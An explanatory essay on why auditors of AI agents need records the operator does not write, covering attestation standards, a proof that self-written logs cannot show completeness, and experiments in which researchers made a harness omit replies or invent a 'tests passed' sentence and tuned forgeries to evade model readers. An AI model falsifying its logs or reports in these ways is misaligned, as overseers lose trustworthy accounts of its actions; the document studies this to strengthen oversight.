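# Why the party that verifies an AI agent should be separate from the platform that runs it

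## Who runs an AI agent, who checks it, and what attestation means

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools, for example to send email or edit files, with limited supervision. Companies that sell or use agents make claims about them, such as that a person approves every payment or that every action is logged. Customers rely on these claims when they hand over documents, and insurers rely on them when they set premiums. Very few of them can watch the agent at work, so they depend on someone else to check what it did.

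Very often the company that runs the agent does that check itself. It writes the record of the agent's actions, reads the record and states that all is in order. A formal statement that the examined party makes about itself is a *self-attestation*. An *independent evaluation* is a judgement by a separate party that chooses its own tests and gathers evidence the examined party did not write. A check can also fall between the two, and it is often hard to tell where, because accountants, product certifiers and computer engineers use "attestation" to mean different things.

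### The parties to one email

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) presents a teaching case with made-up records. A firm has an agent that may read one folder of documents, summarise it and email documents out. The firm says that no email goes to an outside address without a person's approval. On 6 March 2026, the agent emails an attachment to a press address after a confirmation in its chat window.

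Several parties were involved in sending that email. The agent requested it, but a model by itself only produces text. The *harness*, the software that drives the agent, turned the request into a call to the mail tool. The harness normally also writes the record of the run, and *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines it by these two jobs together. The *operator* is the firm that deploys and runs the agent, and the *model provider* is the company that supplies the underlying model. The *platform* consists of the harness, the hosting and the model service, along with whoever controls them.

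An auditor examines the agent and the organisation behind it, together called the *audited party*, to find out what happened. A *relying party*, such as a regulator or the client whose papers were in the folder, acts on the result.

All of these are roles, and one company can fill several. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that developers of the most capable models often deploy them too, while many other companies only deploy or integrate what someone else built. A model provider that sells a finished agent on its own servers supplies the model, writes the harness, runs the agent and keeps the log. If a firm rents a model and drives it with a harness from a third company, those jobs are split among three organisations, and an auditor with no ties to the firm might still belong to the model provider. Calling an auditor "independent" therefore means little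 without saying whom the auditor is independent of. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, likewise defines independence as the freedom of one person or organisation from the control or authority of another.

In the email case, whether a record is independent depends on who counts as the audited party. Three logs cover the March email. The harness keeps one, and the authorization server, which issues permissions ("grants") for the agent's actions, keeps a log of those grants. The mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs deliveries. Zhao and colleagues count the agent and the team that runs it as the audited party, and treat the server and the gateway as independent because other teams run them. That may well be good enough for the firm's own board, but a client who distrusts the whole firm has reason to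 doubt it, because the firm's identity team and IT department export those two logs. A *second writer* is a party or component outside the audited party's control that keeps its own record of the same events. The gateway is therefore a second writer when the audited party is the agent team, but not when it is the whole firm.

The ISO/IEC vocabulary classifies checks by who performs them. A first-party check is done by the person or organisation that provides the thing being checked, or that is itself the thing being checked. A check by a consultant who acts for the provider and under its control is also first-party. A second-party check is done by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a buyer, a consumer group or a regulator that applies product law. A third-party check is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. A client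 that sends its own engineers to inspect the document agent is therefore making a second-party check, which can still be a good independent evaluation.

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) grade the auditor's position from 0 to 3 because they think a yes-or-no use of "independent" is too coarse for agents. Self-review gets 0, a second team in the same reporting line gets 1, and a separate organisation paid by the audited party gets 2. An auditor gets 3 if someone other than the audited party appoints and pays it, and it has access rights it can enforce. They say the audited party pays for most third-party audits of algorithms today. Paying an auditor is not in itself control in the ISO/IEC sense, though it may bring some control.

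### From the event to the opinion

The *audit chain* runs from an email leaving the firm to a client deciding to trust the agent. Its steps are event, record, storage, examination, opinion and reliance. At each step, someone has to take something from the previous step on trust.

The event here is the delivery of the email, and the record is what the harness writes about it. Anyone who reads the record assumes that the harness logged every event and described each one correctly. Even an accurate entry may prove less than it seems to. For the March email, the agent's log contains a confirmation under a user's name, which is evidence only of an event in an interface. The firm's policy required a prior grant that named the recipient and the attachment and had a signed-in person's approval, but the authorization server had issued no such grant.

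Storage can at best preserve the records that reach it, and it can also lose them. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, one hour of the server's log was lost in a storage migration, so nobody can now tell whether a grant for a certain email ever existed. The examiner assumes that the files received are complete and that no one altered them on the way. This is a large assumption with agents because, as Ghanem and Al-Bander point out, the evidence behind an audit opinion usually comes from the system under audit, as logs, traces and self-reports that the agent, its provider or its host could have changed.

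An auditor's opinion is limited by what the auditor examined. If the auditor read a sample of emails, any conclusion about the rest is an inference. The relying party, who may read only the conclusion, trusts that the auditor is competent and free from pressure, and that the opinion addresses the right claim. Zhao and colleagues rewrite the firm's loose claim so that it covers emails with attachments, sent to outside addresses between 1 and 31 March, under version 3 of one policy. A client worried about emails sent in April could not rely on a clean opinion on that claim, because it would not cover them.

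If an event is left out of the record, it will also be missing from every later step, unless the examiner has another source for it, such as the gateway's delivery log in this case. In a typical deployment, the operator controls the agent, the record and the storage, and often chooses the examiner too.

Cryptography can secure the storage step. A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and changing even one comma in the file changes the hash. The gateway in the teaching case computes the hash of every attachment it delivers, so an auditor can tell whether the document that went out is the one a person approved. A *digital signature* is made with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key signed exactly those data. In a *hash chain*, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so a later edit to an old entry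 breaks the links after it. Someone who holds both the whole log and the signing key can still change an entry and recompute everything after it, so careful designers give a recent hash, called a checkpoint, to another party. These methods protect *integrity*, which means that nobody has changed a record since it was written. They do not guarantee *completeness*, which means that the record contains every relevant event. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a signed and chained log that passes verification with three emails in it, while the gateway shows four from the same account.

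### Three meanings of attestation

In accounting, attestation is work that an outsider does. The PCAOB's *Attest Engagements*, a standard of the United States board that oversees the auditors of public companies, covers reports by a certified public accountant on a subject, or on a claim about it, for which another party is responsible. The accountant is the "attester" and should not take on the responsible party's role. The PCAOB's *AT Section 9101*, an interpretation of that standard, gives the example of a defence contractor that answers a questionnaire about itself and may then ask its independent accountant to examine the answers and express a conclusion on them. The answers are the contractor's own statement, which is not attested until the accountant reports on it.

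ISAE 3000 is the international standard for assurance work outside historical financial accounts. As set out in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), it requires at least three parties. The *responsible party* answers for the thing under examination, the *practitioner* obtains evidence and expresses a conclusion, and the *intended users* use that conclusion to make decisions. For the document agent, these would be the operator, the auditor and the client. The practitioner cannot be the responsible party, an intended user or the party that commissions the work. The responsible party may commission the work, and may be an intended user if it is not the only one. An operator may therefore hire an auditor to examine its report on its own agent, but if it examines the agent itself and publishes the conclusion, it falls outside the standard because there is no separate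 practitioner.

The practitioner also has powers that an employee with a checklist lacks. Others may help settle what the engagement requires, but the practitioner decides the nature, timing and extent of the procedures. The practitioner must decline an engagement if the client's limits on the work would prevent a conclusion, unless law or regulation requires acceptance. If the evidence later falls short and a qualified conclusion would not be enough for the users, the practitioner must disclaim a conclusion or, where the law allows, withdraw. The accountants' ethics code, on which the standard relies, lists self-review among the threats a practitioner must address.

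In product certification, "attestation" has a broader meaning. ISO/IEC define it as issuing a statement, based on a decision, that something has been shown to meet specified requirements. The definition does not specify who issues the statement. A first-party attestation is called a *declaration* and a third-party attestation is called a *certification*, while second-party attestation has no special name. (*Accreditation* is a third-party attestation that a certifier or laboratory is competent and impartial.) A manufacturer that tests its own product and signs a declaration has fully met the standard's definition of attestation. ISO/IEC add that such a statement does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee.

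Attestation has a different meaning again in computing. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a document from the body that develops the internet's technical standards, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues call the device under examination the "Attester". The device produces evidence about its own state, typically signed measurements of its hardware and software, including the code it has loaded. A "Verifier" appraises that evidence, and a "Relying Party" acts on the result. For example, a bank's server might refuse to deal with a machine that is not in a known good state. This reverses the accounting usage, in which the attester is the person who examines.

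In the layered designs that Birkholz and colleagues describe, each layer of the machine measures the next one before starting it, so the upper layers do not report on themselves. The hardware's manufacturer usually vouches for the bottom layer, and the Verifier has to trust that manufacturer. But the architecture allows one entity to hold several roles, so the same company can run both the device and the Verifier.

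A seller can therefore truthfully write "attested" on a product page when no independent person has ever looked at the agent. If the seller's servers produce signed evidence that the approved version of the harness was running, and the seller's own Verifier accepts it, that is attestation in the computing sense. If the seller tests the agent against a list of requirements and signs a statement that it passed, that is attestation in the ISO/IEC sense, a declaration. The hardware evidence may be strong evidence of which code ran, but it doesn't show whether a person approved the email of 6 March. A buyer with a background in finance will read "attested" and picture an accountant's report. The buyer would do better to ask who issued the statement, who controls the issuer, and what the statement covers.

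### Who asks, who writes and who signs

Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification from evaluation, which people often confuse. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that operates it. Verification starts from a claim by the audited party, but evaluation doesn't have to. This accounts for much of the difference between the last two columns below.

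| | Self-attestation | Attestation by an outsider | Independent evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the questions | Audited party | Audited party or client picks the claim and the criteria; outsider normally picks the tests | Evaluator |
| Who writes the evidence | Audited party | Largely the audited party, with the outsider's own checks added | Evaluator or a second writer |
| Who signs | Audited party | Outsider | Evaluator |
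| Who can withhold the opinion | Audited party | Outsider | Evaluator |

The middle column needs the closest reading because it is easy to assume that an outsider who signs a report also decided what to examine. Under the PCAOB standard, the responsible party or the client selects the criteria. The accountant must judge whether they are suitable, including whether they are free from bias and complete enough that nothing relevant is left out, but does not set the topic. An operator could ask for a report on whether its external emails have log entries without asking whether a person approved the emails. The accountant has an even smaller role in an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, carrying out steps settled in advance with the client and reporting the findings without a conclusion. This is an attest engagement under the PCAOB standard but does not count as assurance under ISAE 3000.

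ISAE 3000 also provides for a "direct engagement", in which the practitioner does the measuring. This comes closer to the right-hand column than an attestation engagement, in which someone else does the measuring and the practitioner checks the result. The operator cannot turn a direct engagement into an attestation engagement afterwards by attaching a statement that accepts responsibility for the figures. Even a direct engagement may rely on the operator's logs, though, and to that extent it falls short of independent evaluation as defined here.

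The bottom row also needs a qualification, because an evaluator that can withhold an opinion may not be free to publish one. Brundage and colleagues report that when AI developers give assessors access to non-public information, they usually do so under bespoke contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An evaluator may therefore be able to refuse to sign but be barred from telling the relying party that it refused.

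Self-attestation still has value. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, says that companies assessing their own systems have better access to the relevant material, and that internal evaluation was the more mature practice at the time. Independent evaluations often start from self-assessments. The agency also warned that if companies are forced to disclose their self-assessments, they may assess themselves less rigorously. It still thought self-assessment was unlikely to be sufficient, because companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would.

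An insider's main advantage is access, which independence alone does not provide. The operator's engineers know, or can find out, which of the agent's tools bypass the mail gateway. An outside evaluator may not know to ask, and one who gets only the public product and published documentation could have no conflicts of interest and still miss the email to the press. Brundage and colleagues therefore include deep, secure access to non-public information in their definition of a frontier AI audit, which also requires that a third party carry it out.

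## Why a record written by the audited party cannot confirm a claim

If an operator and its agent wrote all the material an auditor receives, the auditor may be able to prove a claim about the agent false but cannot prove it true. This holds even if the operator hands over everything it has, including every log, every settings file and the keys for checking its signatures. Zhao and colleagues give a short proof in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the October 2026 paper from which the email case comes. The proof is hard to fault, but its assumptions and their fit with a real deployment are more open to question.

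### What a claim must specify

Nobody can check the claim "our agent is safe" as it stands, because it leaves open what would count as unsafe, and when. Zhao and colleagues call a claim *auditable* when it comes with four things, all of them settled before anyone reaches a verdict. For the March emails they are:

- The policy and its version. Here it is version 3 of P-7, the firm's rule that a person must approve a grant for the recipient and the attachment beforehand. A grant that the agent obtains on its own behalf does not count.
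- The actions and the period, here the emails with attachments that the agent sent to outside addresses from 1 to 31 March.
- The records that would settle the claim, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and the writer of each. Here they are the logs of the agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway.
- The decision rule, which lays down what the records must contain for each verdict.

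The resulting rule is narrower than the firm's claim that a person approves every external email. It allows one grant to list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve a batch at once. Had the rule not been settled early, the firm might have argued after 6 March that a click in the chat window counts as approval. Similarly, the assurance standard ISAE 3000 requires the practitioner to consider, before accepting an engagement, whether the criteria are suitable and whether the necessary evidence is obtainable.

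An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim. The claim is *contradicted* when the records establish that the agent took an action within the claim's scope that broke the policy. If the breach is that something was missing, such as a grant, the record that should hold it must be complete for the period. The claim is *supported* when there is evidence that the records capture every action in scope, and each of those actions follows the policy. Otherwise the claim is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

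The undecidable verdict comes from *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by several of the same people. *Auditable Agents* proved that if a policy depends on a field that none of the relevant records contains, nobody can decide from those records whether the agent complied. For example, a log of ten thousand emails with no approval field cannot show whether the agent followed a policy about approvals. The paper judged one action at a time. A claim about a whole month is harder to support, because the auditor must also know that the agent sent no other emails, and a log written by the audited party cannot establish that.

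### Five states of the March evidence

Zhao and colleagues work through five sets of evidence that the auditor might hold in their made-up case.

| Evidence | What decides the verdict | Who wrote it | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings only | The agent's list of tools and its approval settings | Operator | March claim undecidable |
| Email of 4 March | An approved grant that matches the delivery and the agent's entry | Authorization server, mail gateway, agent | This email met the policy |
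| Email of 6 March | A delivery, and no grant in a complete log of grants | Mail gateway and agent; authorization server | March claim contradicted |
| Email tx-31 | Nothing, because the log of grants for that hour is lost | Authorization server | This email undecidable |
| A fourth email, absent from the agent's log | A delivery from a shared account | Mail gateway | This email undecidable |

The auditor learns from the settings that the agent is allowed to email any domain, although its task involves only one outside lawyer, and that the firm configured an approval step. This is useful for establishing what the agent could do, but it doesn't show what the agent did in March, because a settings file contains no emails.

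The agent's entry for the 4 March email lists a grant. The authorization server recorded a user's approval of that grant at 10:02:11, for the same recipient and attachment hash. The gateway delivered the email four seconds later, and the hash it computed itself also matches. Three separately written records agree, so this email met the policy. To support the claim for the whole month, the auditor would have to match every other March delivery the same way.

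The email of 6 March had a chat confirmation but no grant. The gateway's log shows that the email left the firm, and the agent's own entry shows that the agent sent it. The server's log shows that no grant covered it, provided that the log is complete for the period when someone could have issued one. This email alone contradicts the claim for all of March. The user may still have wanted to send the document, and the verdict doesn't settle legal responsibility.

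No surviving record shows a grant for email tx-31 either, but the server lost its log of grants for the hour when the email was sent, so the verdict is different. An auditor who reported a violation would be treating a missing record as proof that no grant was made. Zhao and colleagues would have the auditor report the lost log separately, as a record-keeping failure.

The fourth email is the most important evidence about self-attestation. The gateway recorded it, but the agent's signed log does not contain it and still passes verification. The agent may have sent the email by a route that its log does not cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Verification cannot show which explanation is correct, because the signatures cover only the entries that the agent supplied. The server holds no grant for the email, so it would contradict the claim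 if the agent sent it. To find out whether the agent did, the auditor needs another record, such as the gateway's record of which program connected to it. Without the gateway, the auditor would have seen an intact log of three emails and had no reason to ask about a fourth.

### Two histories with the same log

The proof generalises from the fourth email. Its model has two kinds of writer. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out actions, but it never records one it did not take. An independent writer, such as the gateway, is outside the audited party's control and accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party cannot alter or forge those records. If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the approval counts in the model as the account holder's own.

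A *world* is one possible history of the period, records included, that fits these assumptions. A *rule* is any procedure that reads records and returns one of the three verdicts. A rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. Write R(w) for the records that the rule reads in world w. Lemma 1 is then:

If R(w₁) = R(w₂), and the claim is true in w₁ but false in w₂, a sound rule returns "undecidable" in both worlds.

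Suppose the claim is that every email the agent sent had a valid grant. In w₁, the agent sends emails a and b, each with a valid grant, and logs them both. In w₂, it also sends c, which has no grant, and leaves c out of the log. The log is the same in both worlds, so a rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in w₂, and "contradicted" would be wrong in w₁. A more experienced auditor or a better program would do no better, since the lemma covers every rule that reads the same records.

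Zhao and colleagues draw three corollaries from this. Corollary 1 concerns coverage. If, in every world, one more violation could have happened without changing any independent record that the rule reads, then a sound rule never returns "supported". That verdict would be wrong if the claim is false. If the claim is true, one more violation could have made it false, and the audited party could have left that violation out of its own records. The rule would then read the same records in both cases, so by Lemma 1 it cannot return "supported". The corollary always covers a rule that reads only the audited party's records, because such a rule reads no independent record that could change.

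Corollary 2 applies the same reasoning to approvals. If the only evidence that someone approved an email is a line in the agent's log, the same line could exist even if nobody approved anything, because the paper's model rules out invented actions but not invented approvals. An independent record of the approval is not enough if it omits a value the policy depends on. For example, if the server's grant lists the recipient but not the attachment, the person may have approved a different document.

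Under the condition of Corollary 1, a sound rule cannot return "supported" even if the audited party signs its entries, chains them together and gives checkpoints to an outsider. Corollary 3 establishes this limit on integrity measures. The omitted email was never among the entries, so its absence breaks no signature and the outsider's checkpoint still matches the log.

Contradicting the claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. Proposition 1 deals with policies that, like P-7, require a grant for each action. If the records show one action in scope, and a complete log of grants contains none that covers it, the claim is false in every world with those records. Because the claim is about every email, one exception refutes it, while supporting it requires the auditor to rule out exceptions that nobody recorded.

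The audited party's own log can therefore help disprove its claim but cannot confirm it. The agent's 6 March entry was part of the evidence against the claim. If the firm had made a simpler promise, such as that the agent never emails anyone outside the firm, one outside address in the log would be enough to disprove it. A log listing only inside addresses, however many, would not establish that the firm had kept its promise.

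### Occurrence and completeness

Financial auditors have terms for this in ISA 315, an international standard that lists the kinds of assertion that accounts contain about transactions and events. The accountancy body ACCA reproduces the list. *Occurrence* means that the recorded transactions and events took place and relate to the entity. *Completeness* means the same as it does for an agent's log.

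An auditor tests occurrence (whether the logged actions happened) and completeness (whether all the actions were logged) in opposite directions. For occurrence, the auditor picks an entry in the agent's log and looks for the matching delivery in the gateway's log. For completeness, the auditor picks a delivery in the gateway's log and looks for the matching entry in the agent's. If the agent's log lists three emails and the gateway's log shows those three and a fourth, a test of occurrence finds nothing wrong, however carefully the auditor performs it. A test of completeness finds the fourth email. The agent may not have sent that email, since other people can use the account.

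A financial auditor can often start from an outside source, such as a bank that will confirm a balance by letter. Zhao and colleagues point out that an agent's log has no such counterpart by default, because the agent writes the log and nothing else records each action. Someone has to set up a second record before the agent acts.

Comparing two records takes care even when both exist. *Transformation Evidence and Coverage Reconciliation for Auditable Data Disclosure* (Doğru, 2026), a draft for the body that develops the internet's technical standards, describes a method for a gateway between an AI assistant and a database. The gateway issues a signed receipt for each access, and the database keeps its own activity counters. A query that bypasses the gateway raises a counter but produces no receipt. If any counter is lower at the end of the period than at the start, someone has reset or altered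 it, and the comparison fails for the whole period.

A later version of the draft, Doğru's *Disclosure Evidence* (2026), describes a deployment in which the gateway's clock and the database's clock differed by three seconds. A gap like that can push a receipt outside the period and make it look as if a query bypassed the gateway, even when the set of receipts is complete. The later version treats such items as indeterminate and forbids reporting them as matched. Even a comparison with no discrepancies shows the auditor only that someone issued a receipt for a table, not that every query had one, because one receipt that names a table can account for any number of queries to it.

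### Whether a tamper-evident log is enough

Vendors often offer tamper-evident logs as audit trails. With such a log, an operator that discovers a breach on Friday cannot delete Tuesday's entry without detection if an outsider already holds Wednesday's checkpoint. A second record is still necessary because Corollary 3 applies to entries that the agent never wrote.

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a log on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Even a log at the highest level can be missing events. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log that detected every edit, deletion, reordering and forked history in tests. The paper explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, because the system protects the events that reach the recorder but cannot guarantee that all events do.

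Entries can also go missing when everyone is honest. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that decides whether an agent's tool calls may run and adds each decision to a hash chain in a database. Shaw set the database to confirm each entry before it was safely on disk, then crashed the database in five runs. Seven decisions that clients had already received were missing afterwards, at least one in each run. All five chains still verified because each had lost only its newest entries. Shaw found the losses only by comparing the chains with the clients' own records of the decisions they had received.

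The best defense of self-written logs is probably that better engineering can prevent that kind of loss. In its normal configuration, the service saves each decision to disk before it answers, and does not answer if the save fails. Shaw ran this version 70 times on one laptop, with 13 kinds of fault and 155,946 requests, and found no missing decisions. An operator could build its agent the same way, so that no action goes ahead without a log entry. However, Shaw assumes that the operator is honest and that every call goes through the service, and notes that an action that bypasses the service leaves no evidence. Before relying on the log, a client would need to check both assumptions using something other than the log itself.

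Serial numbers are another possible remedy, if someone other than the agent assigns them. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose recorders at five points that an agent must pass to act, such as calls to the model and calls to tools. Each recorder numbers the entries on its own channel, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the numbering. If the agent numbered the entries itself, it could leave an email out of the record and give its number to the next one, leaving no gap. The outside recorders are in effect second writers, and they cover only the channels where someone has placed them.

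### How far the argument holds

If the model lets the audited party omit an action without leaving a trace, that party's log cannot show that nothing is missing. This follows directly from the premises, so it is, as Nian and colleagues say of their own proposition, "not a deep result". The proof is still useful for judging remedies. Stronger signatures and closer reading of the log cannot distinguish the two worlds, but an independent record of the missing email can.

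An auditor cannot assume that a recorded action took place, because the audited party may invent actions as well as omit them. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues made a harness add a sentence that the model had never produced, and the harness's own hash chain verified every time. The threat model of Sardianos and colleagues includes a recorder that fabricates entries. Even an honest recorder can produce a misleading entry. In a test of Shaw's service with its real client software, the chain held a decision for a call that the client had refused to run.

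The three corollaries still hold without the assumption, because dropping it only adds possible worlds, and the pairs with identical records are still among them. Dropping it does, however, weaken the case against the agent. On 6 March the gateway showed that an email left the firm, but the agent's own entry tied that email to the agent. If someone could have invented the entry, and other people use the account, the verdict becomes undecidable, as it is for the fourth email. To keep the contradiction, the firm would need the gateway to record which program sent each message.

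Checking the record's form does not catch invented content either. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), a study of what the record of a single decision should contain, relies on the result of Zhao and colleagues. Brandes wrote mechanical checks for such records and found that a false record passes all of them. A reader needs evidence from outside the record to learn whether it is true.

The model also requires the independent writers to be accurate and outside the audited party's control. For a client that distrusts the whole firm, no log in the email case meets that condition. Corollary 1 then applies to all three logs together, and even the email of 4 March no longer has a clean result. Doğru reaches a similar conclusion about databases. An operator with administrative access can suppress the activity counters, so anyone guarding against the operator needs an activity record that the operator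 cannot write to.

A gateway helps only with the emails that pass through it. If the agent can open a webmail site in a browser, or run a program that contacts an outside mail server, it can send a document that appears in neither log. Zhao and colleagues accept that comparing logs cannot rule out an action that bypassed every recorded path. An auditor would therefore need further evidence to support the March claim, for example that the firm's network blocks every other route for outgoing mail. The corollaries give only necessary conditions, so a firm that names a second writer for each kind of action may still not get a "supported" verdict. Whatever the firm records, an auditor cannot confirm some facts, such as what the person who approved a grant understood.

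Soundness is also a stricter standard than working auditors apply. A sound rule must never be wrong, while auditors take samples and ignore errors too small to matter. Zhao and colleagues leave both practices aside. An auditor who has seen an agent's log match the gateway's for two years has some reason to trust next month's log without checking it. But that reason comes from comparing the log with an independent record, so an auditor who had only the agent's log would not have it.

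Zhao and colleagues did not test their method, but they outline a test. The tester would plant known violations in a full set of records, then delete fields, entries or the whole independent record. The tester would also trim a log and sign it again, and would measure how often auditors reach the right verdict, how often auditors report a contradiction that is not there, and how long each check takes. The results would not affect the proof, but they would show how useful the method is in practice. A made-up case cannot show how many real deployments keep enough independent records for any verdict other than "undecidable" or "contradicted".

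## What happened when researchers falsified agents' records

The proof shows that an audited party can omit an action from its log without a trace. It leaves open how complete agents' records are in practice, whether a careful reader would sense something was wrong, and whether keeping a second record is practical. Dai and colleagues investigated all three questions with coding agents in *Hearsay*. The paper is named after the legal rule that a party cannot prove its case in court by citing what it said earlier outside court.

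### What sixteen agent frameworks record

Dai and colleagues first examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, software packages that each contain a harness, including OpenAI's codex, Google's gemini-cli and OpenHands. None of them keeps a tamper-evident record that an outsider can check against something the running software did not write. Three earned partial credit for an append-only audit log, but a reader has to trust the software that wrote the log. Fourteen of the sixteen either keep no durable record of a session or rewrite and delete parts of that record in normal operation.

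The model Claude Sonnet 5 did the scoring, going over each item three times, and had to quote a file and line as evidence. A DeepSeek model repeated the survey and also found no framework with such a record. People re-judged some of the other scores but none on this property. The survey also left out closed-source products, such as Claude Code, so the finding covers only open frameworks.

Records can be incomplete even when nobody has tampered with them. In 28 untouched runs of a harness called SWE-agent, the model sent 412 tool calls, and 37 of them, spread across 19 runs, are missing from the saved records. Of the missing calls, 21 were sent together with other calls, which SWE-agent refuses, and 14 had an argument that it does not accept. The other two are unexplained. SWE-agent reported these refusals to the model but saved neither the call nor the refusal. The refused calls never ran,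 but an investigator would often want to know what an agent tried to do. If the document agent had tried to email the press and the harness had stopped it, for example, the firm's client would surely want to know.

### How the experiment worked

Five of the surveyed harnesses (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent) each attempted fourteen programming tasks twice. Eight tasks use small new repositories that re-create faults from production software, and six come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source projects. Each task starts with a failing test, and the agent has seven minutes to repair the fault.

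These 140 primary runs used Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent's model. A second set of 140 runs used DeepSeek V4 Pro, and a third set of 84 used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with three of the harnesses. Using models from several vendors matters because a method tuned to one model's records may fail on another's.

In 28 extra runs, Dai and colleagues modified aider to falsify its record as it ran. In 14 of them it left out the model's first reply, and in the other 14 it added a closing sentence that the model never produced, reporting that the whole test suite had passed. They also used a script to edit copies of 115 finished records from the primary runs, removing an entry from 46, rewriting one in 28 and adding an invented one to 41.

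To make the forgeries harder for readers to spot, the script gave invented entries new identifiers and times, and corrected the token counts after a deletion. The researchers then showed Claude both versions of a record side by side and asked which one was altered. At first, Claude was right 84% of the time. After five rounds of repairs to the script, it was right 57.5% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. DeepSeek was still right 61% of the time, so the forgeries remained somewhat detectable.

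A hash chain over aider's own record passed verification in all 28 runs where aider had falsified that record. This was predictable, and Zhao and colleagues cite the result alongside their proof about omissions.

### What readers could tell from the record

It was much less certain in advance whether a reader would notice the falsification. The readers were three models, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each received the harness's record and two files the harness had not written: the failing test's output from before the run and a list of the final changes to the code. Each had to reconstruct the agent's steps, name the fault and say whether the agent had fixed it. In separate sessions, the models judged whether a record had been altered.

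A self-written record is useful for diagnosis. On the primary runs, Claude named the right fault 91% of the time with the record, DeepSeek 81% and Gemini 74%. Given only the final code, none of them got above 17%. Claude was reading runs by its own model, which may have helped it, but it still named the fault in 83% of the DeepSeek runs and 88% of the GPT-5.5 runs.

It also supplied most of the evidence for those answers. A program traced each passage the readers quoted to whoever had written it, and only 16 to 22% of the citations came from the two outside files. The readers also overrated their evidence. Gemini classed 96% of its citations as resting on more than the agent's own words, but the program's figure was 41%, even counting tool output that the harness itself had saved. Five people who did the same exercise named the fault in 11 of 14 runs, and 56% of their citations were to the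 list of final changes, which the harness had not written.

For the question about tampering, each reader saw the 115 altered copies and the 115 clean originals. Twenty people also took part. Each copy received three of their verdicts, and the majority decided the result.

| Reader | Altered copies flagged, of 115 | Clean copies flagged, of 115 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 56 | 6 | 50 |
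| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 | 48 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56 | 23 | 33 |
| Human panel | 42 | 11 | 31 |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged 42% of the genuine records as altered, so an auditor who relied on it would spend much of their time investigating honest runs. Claude had the fewest false alarms and caught about half of the alterations.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows why a detection rate means little by itself. A model acting as judge saw only a user's request and an agent's final reply, and flagged between 34 and 76% of runs with planted faults of four types. None of those faults changed the reply, so the judge's input was identical to that of the clean run and it could not have detected them. It flagged clean runs just as often. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate. The last column above does this with counts,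 and Gemini and Claude are level on that measure.

The same judge did far better when Mohammadi let it see the agent's steps and told it to check each one. It then flagged every fault of those four types and none of 100 clean runs. But the records it read were accurate, so the faults were visible in them. Checking each step is a much weaker defense when the record is false.

A further test by Dai and colleagues supports this. They gave Claude and DeepSeek a mix of honest records and ones that aider had falsified while running, and asked directly whether each was a faithful account. Neither model could tell records with a missing reply from honest ones. Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones, a gap too small to be useful. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 with a missing reply unfaithful, and 11 of 14 honest ones.

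When Claude was looking for problems, it picked out all 14 records with the invented sentence about the tests, since no test output accompanied it. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that a similar manipulation misled other judges. Researchers rewrote the reasoning that agents had recorded during web tasks but left the actions and observations unchanged. This raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90% across 800 runs. Inventing signs of progress misled the judges more than changing the style of the reasoning did. Adding warnings to the judge's instructions and giving it more computing time reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

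### Comparing two records of the same run

As a remedy, Dai and colleagues tested keeping a second record of the agent's activity in a *ledger* that the harness does not control. Every harness must call the model and act on its environment to do its work, so they placed recorders at those two points. A relay between the harness and the model logs every request and reply, and another recorder logs every program that starts and every file that changes in the environment. Both write to the same ledger, which is hash-chained, and a public service timestamps its latest row.

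The harness still writes its own record as usual. After the run, a program compares the two accounts:

1. It splits the harness's record into units. A unit is one reply from the model, the content of one tool call, or one tool output as the harness sent it to the model. Each harness has its own file format, so each needs its own splitting rule of 15 to 26 lines of code.
2. It takes each unit of model traffic in the ledger and looks for it in the record. A unit that is missing from the record is an omission. Dai and colleagues call this direction the *query*.
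3. It takes each unit in the record and looks for it in the ledger. The text must match a single ledger row, so that nobody can assemble a false entry from pieces of two genuine ones. A unit with no match is a fabrication or a rewrite. This direction is the *reverse check*.
4. It discards findings on a short list of exemptions, for text that a harness may legitimately write without sending it to the model.

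The query and the reverse check are the tests that financial auditors call completeness and occurrence. When aider left out the model's first reply, the query found that reply in the ledger but not in the record. When aider added the sentence about passing tests, the reverse check found no match for it in the ledger. Together, the two checks exposed all 28 falsified runs without relying on a reader's sense that something was wrong.

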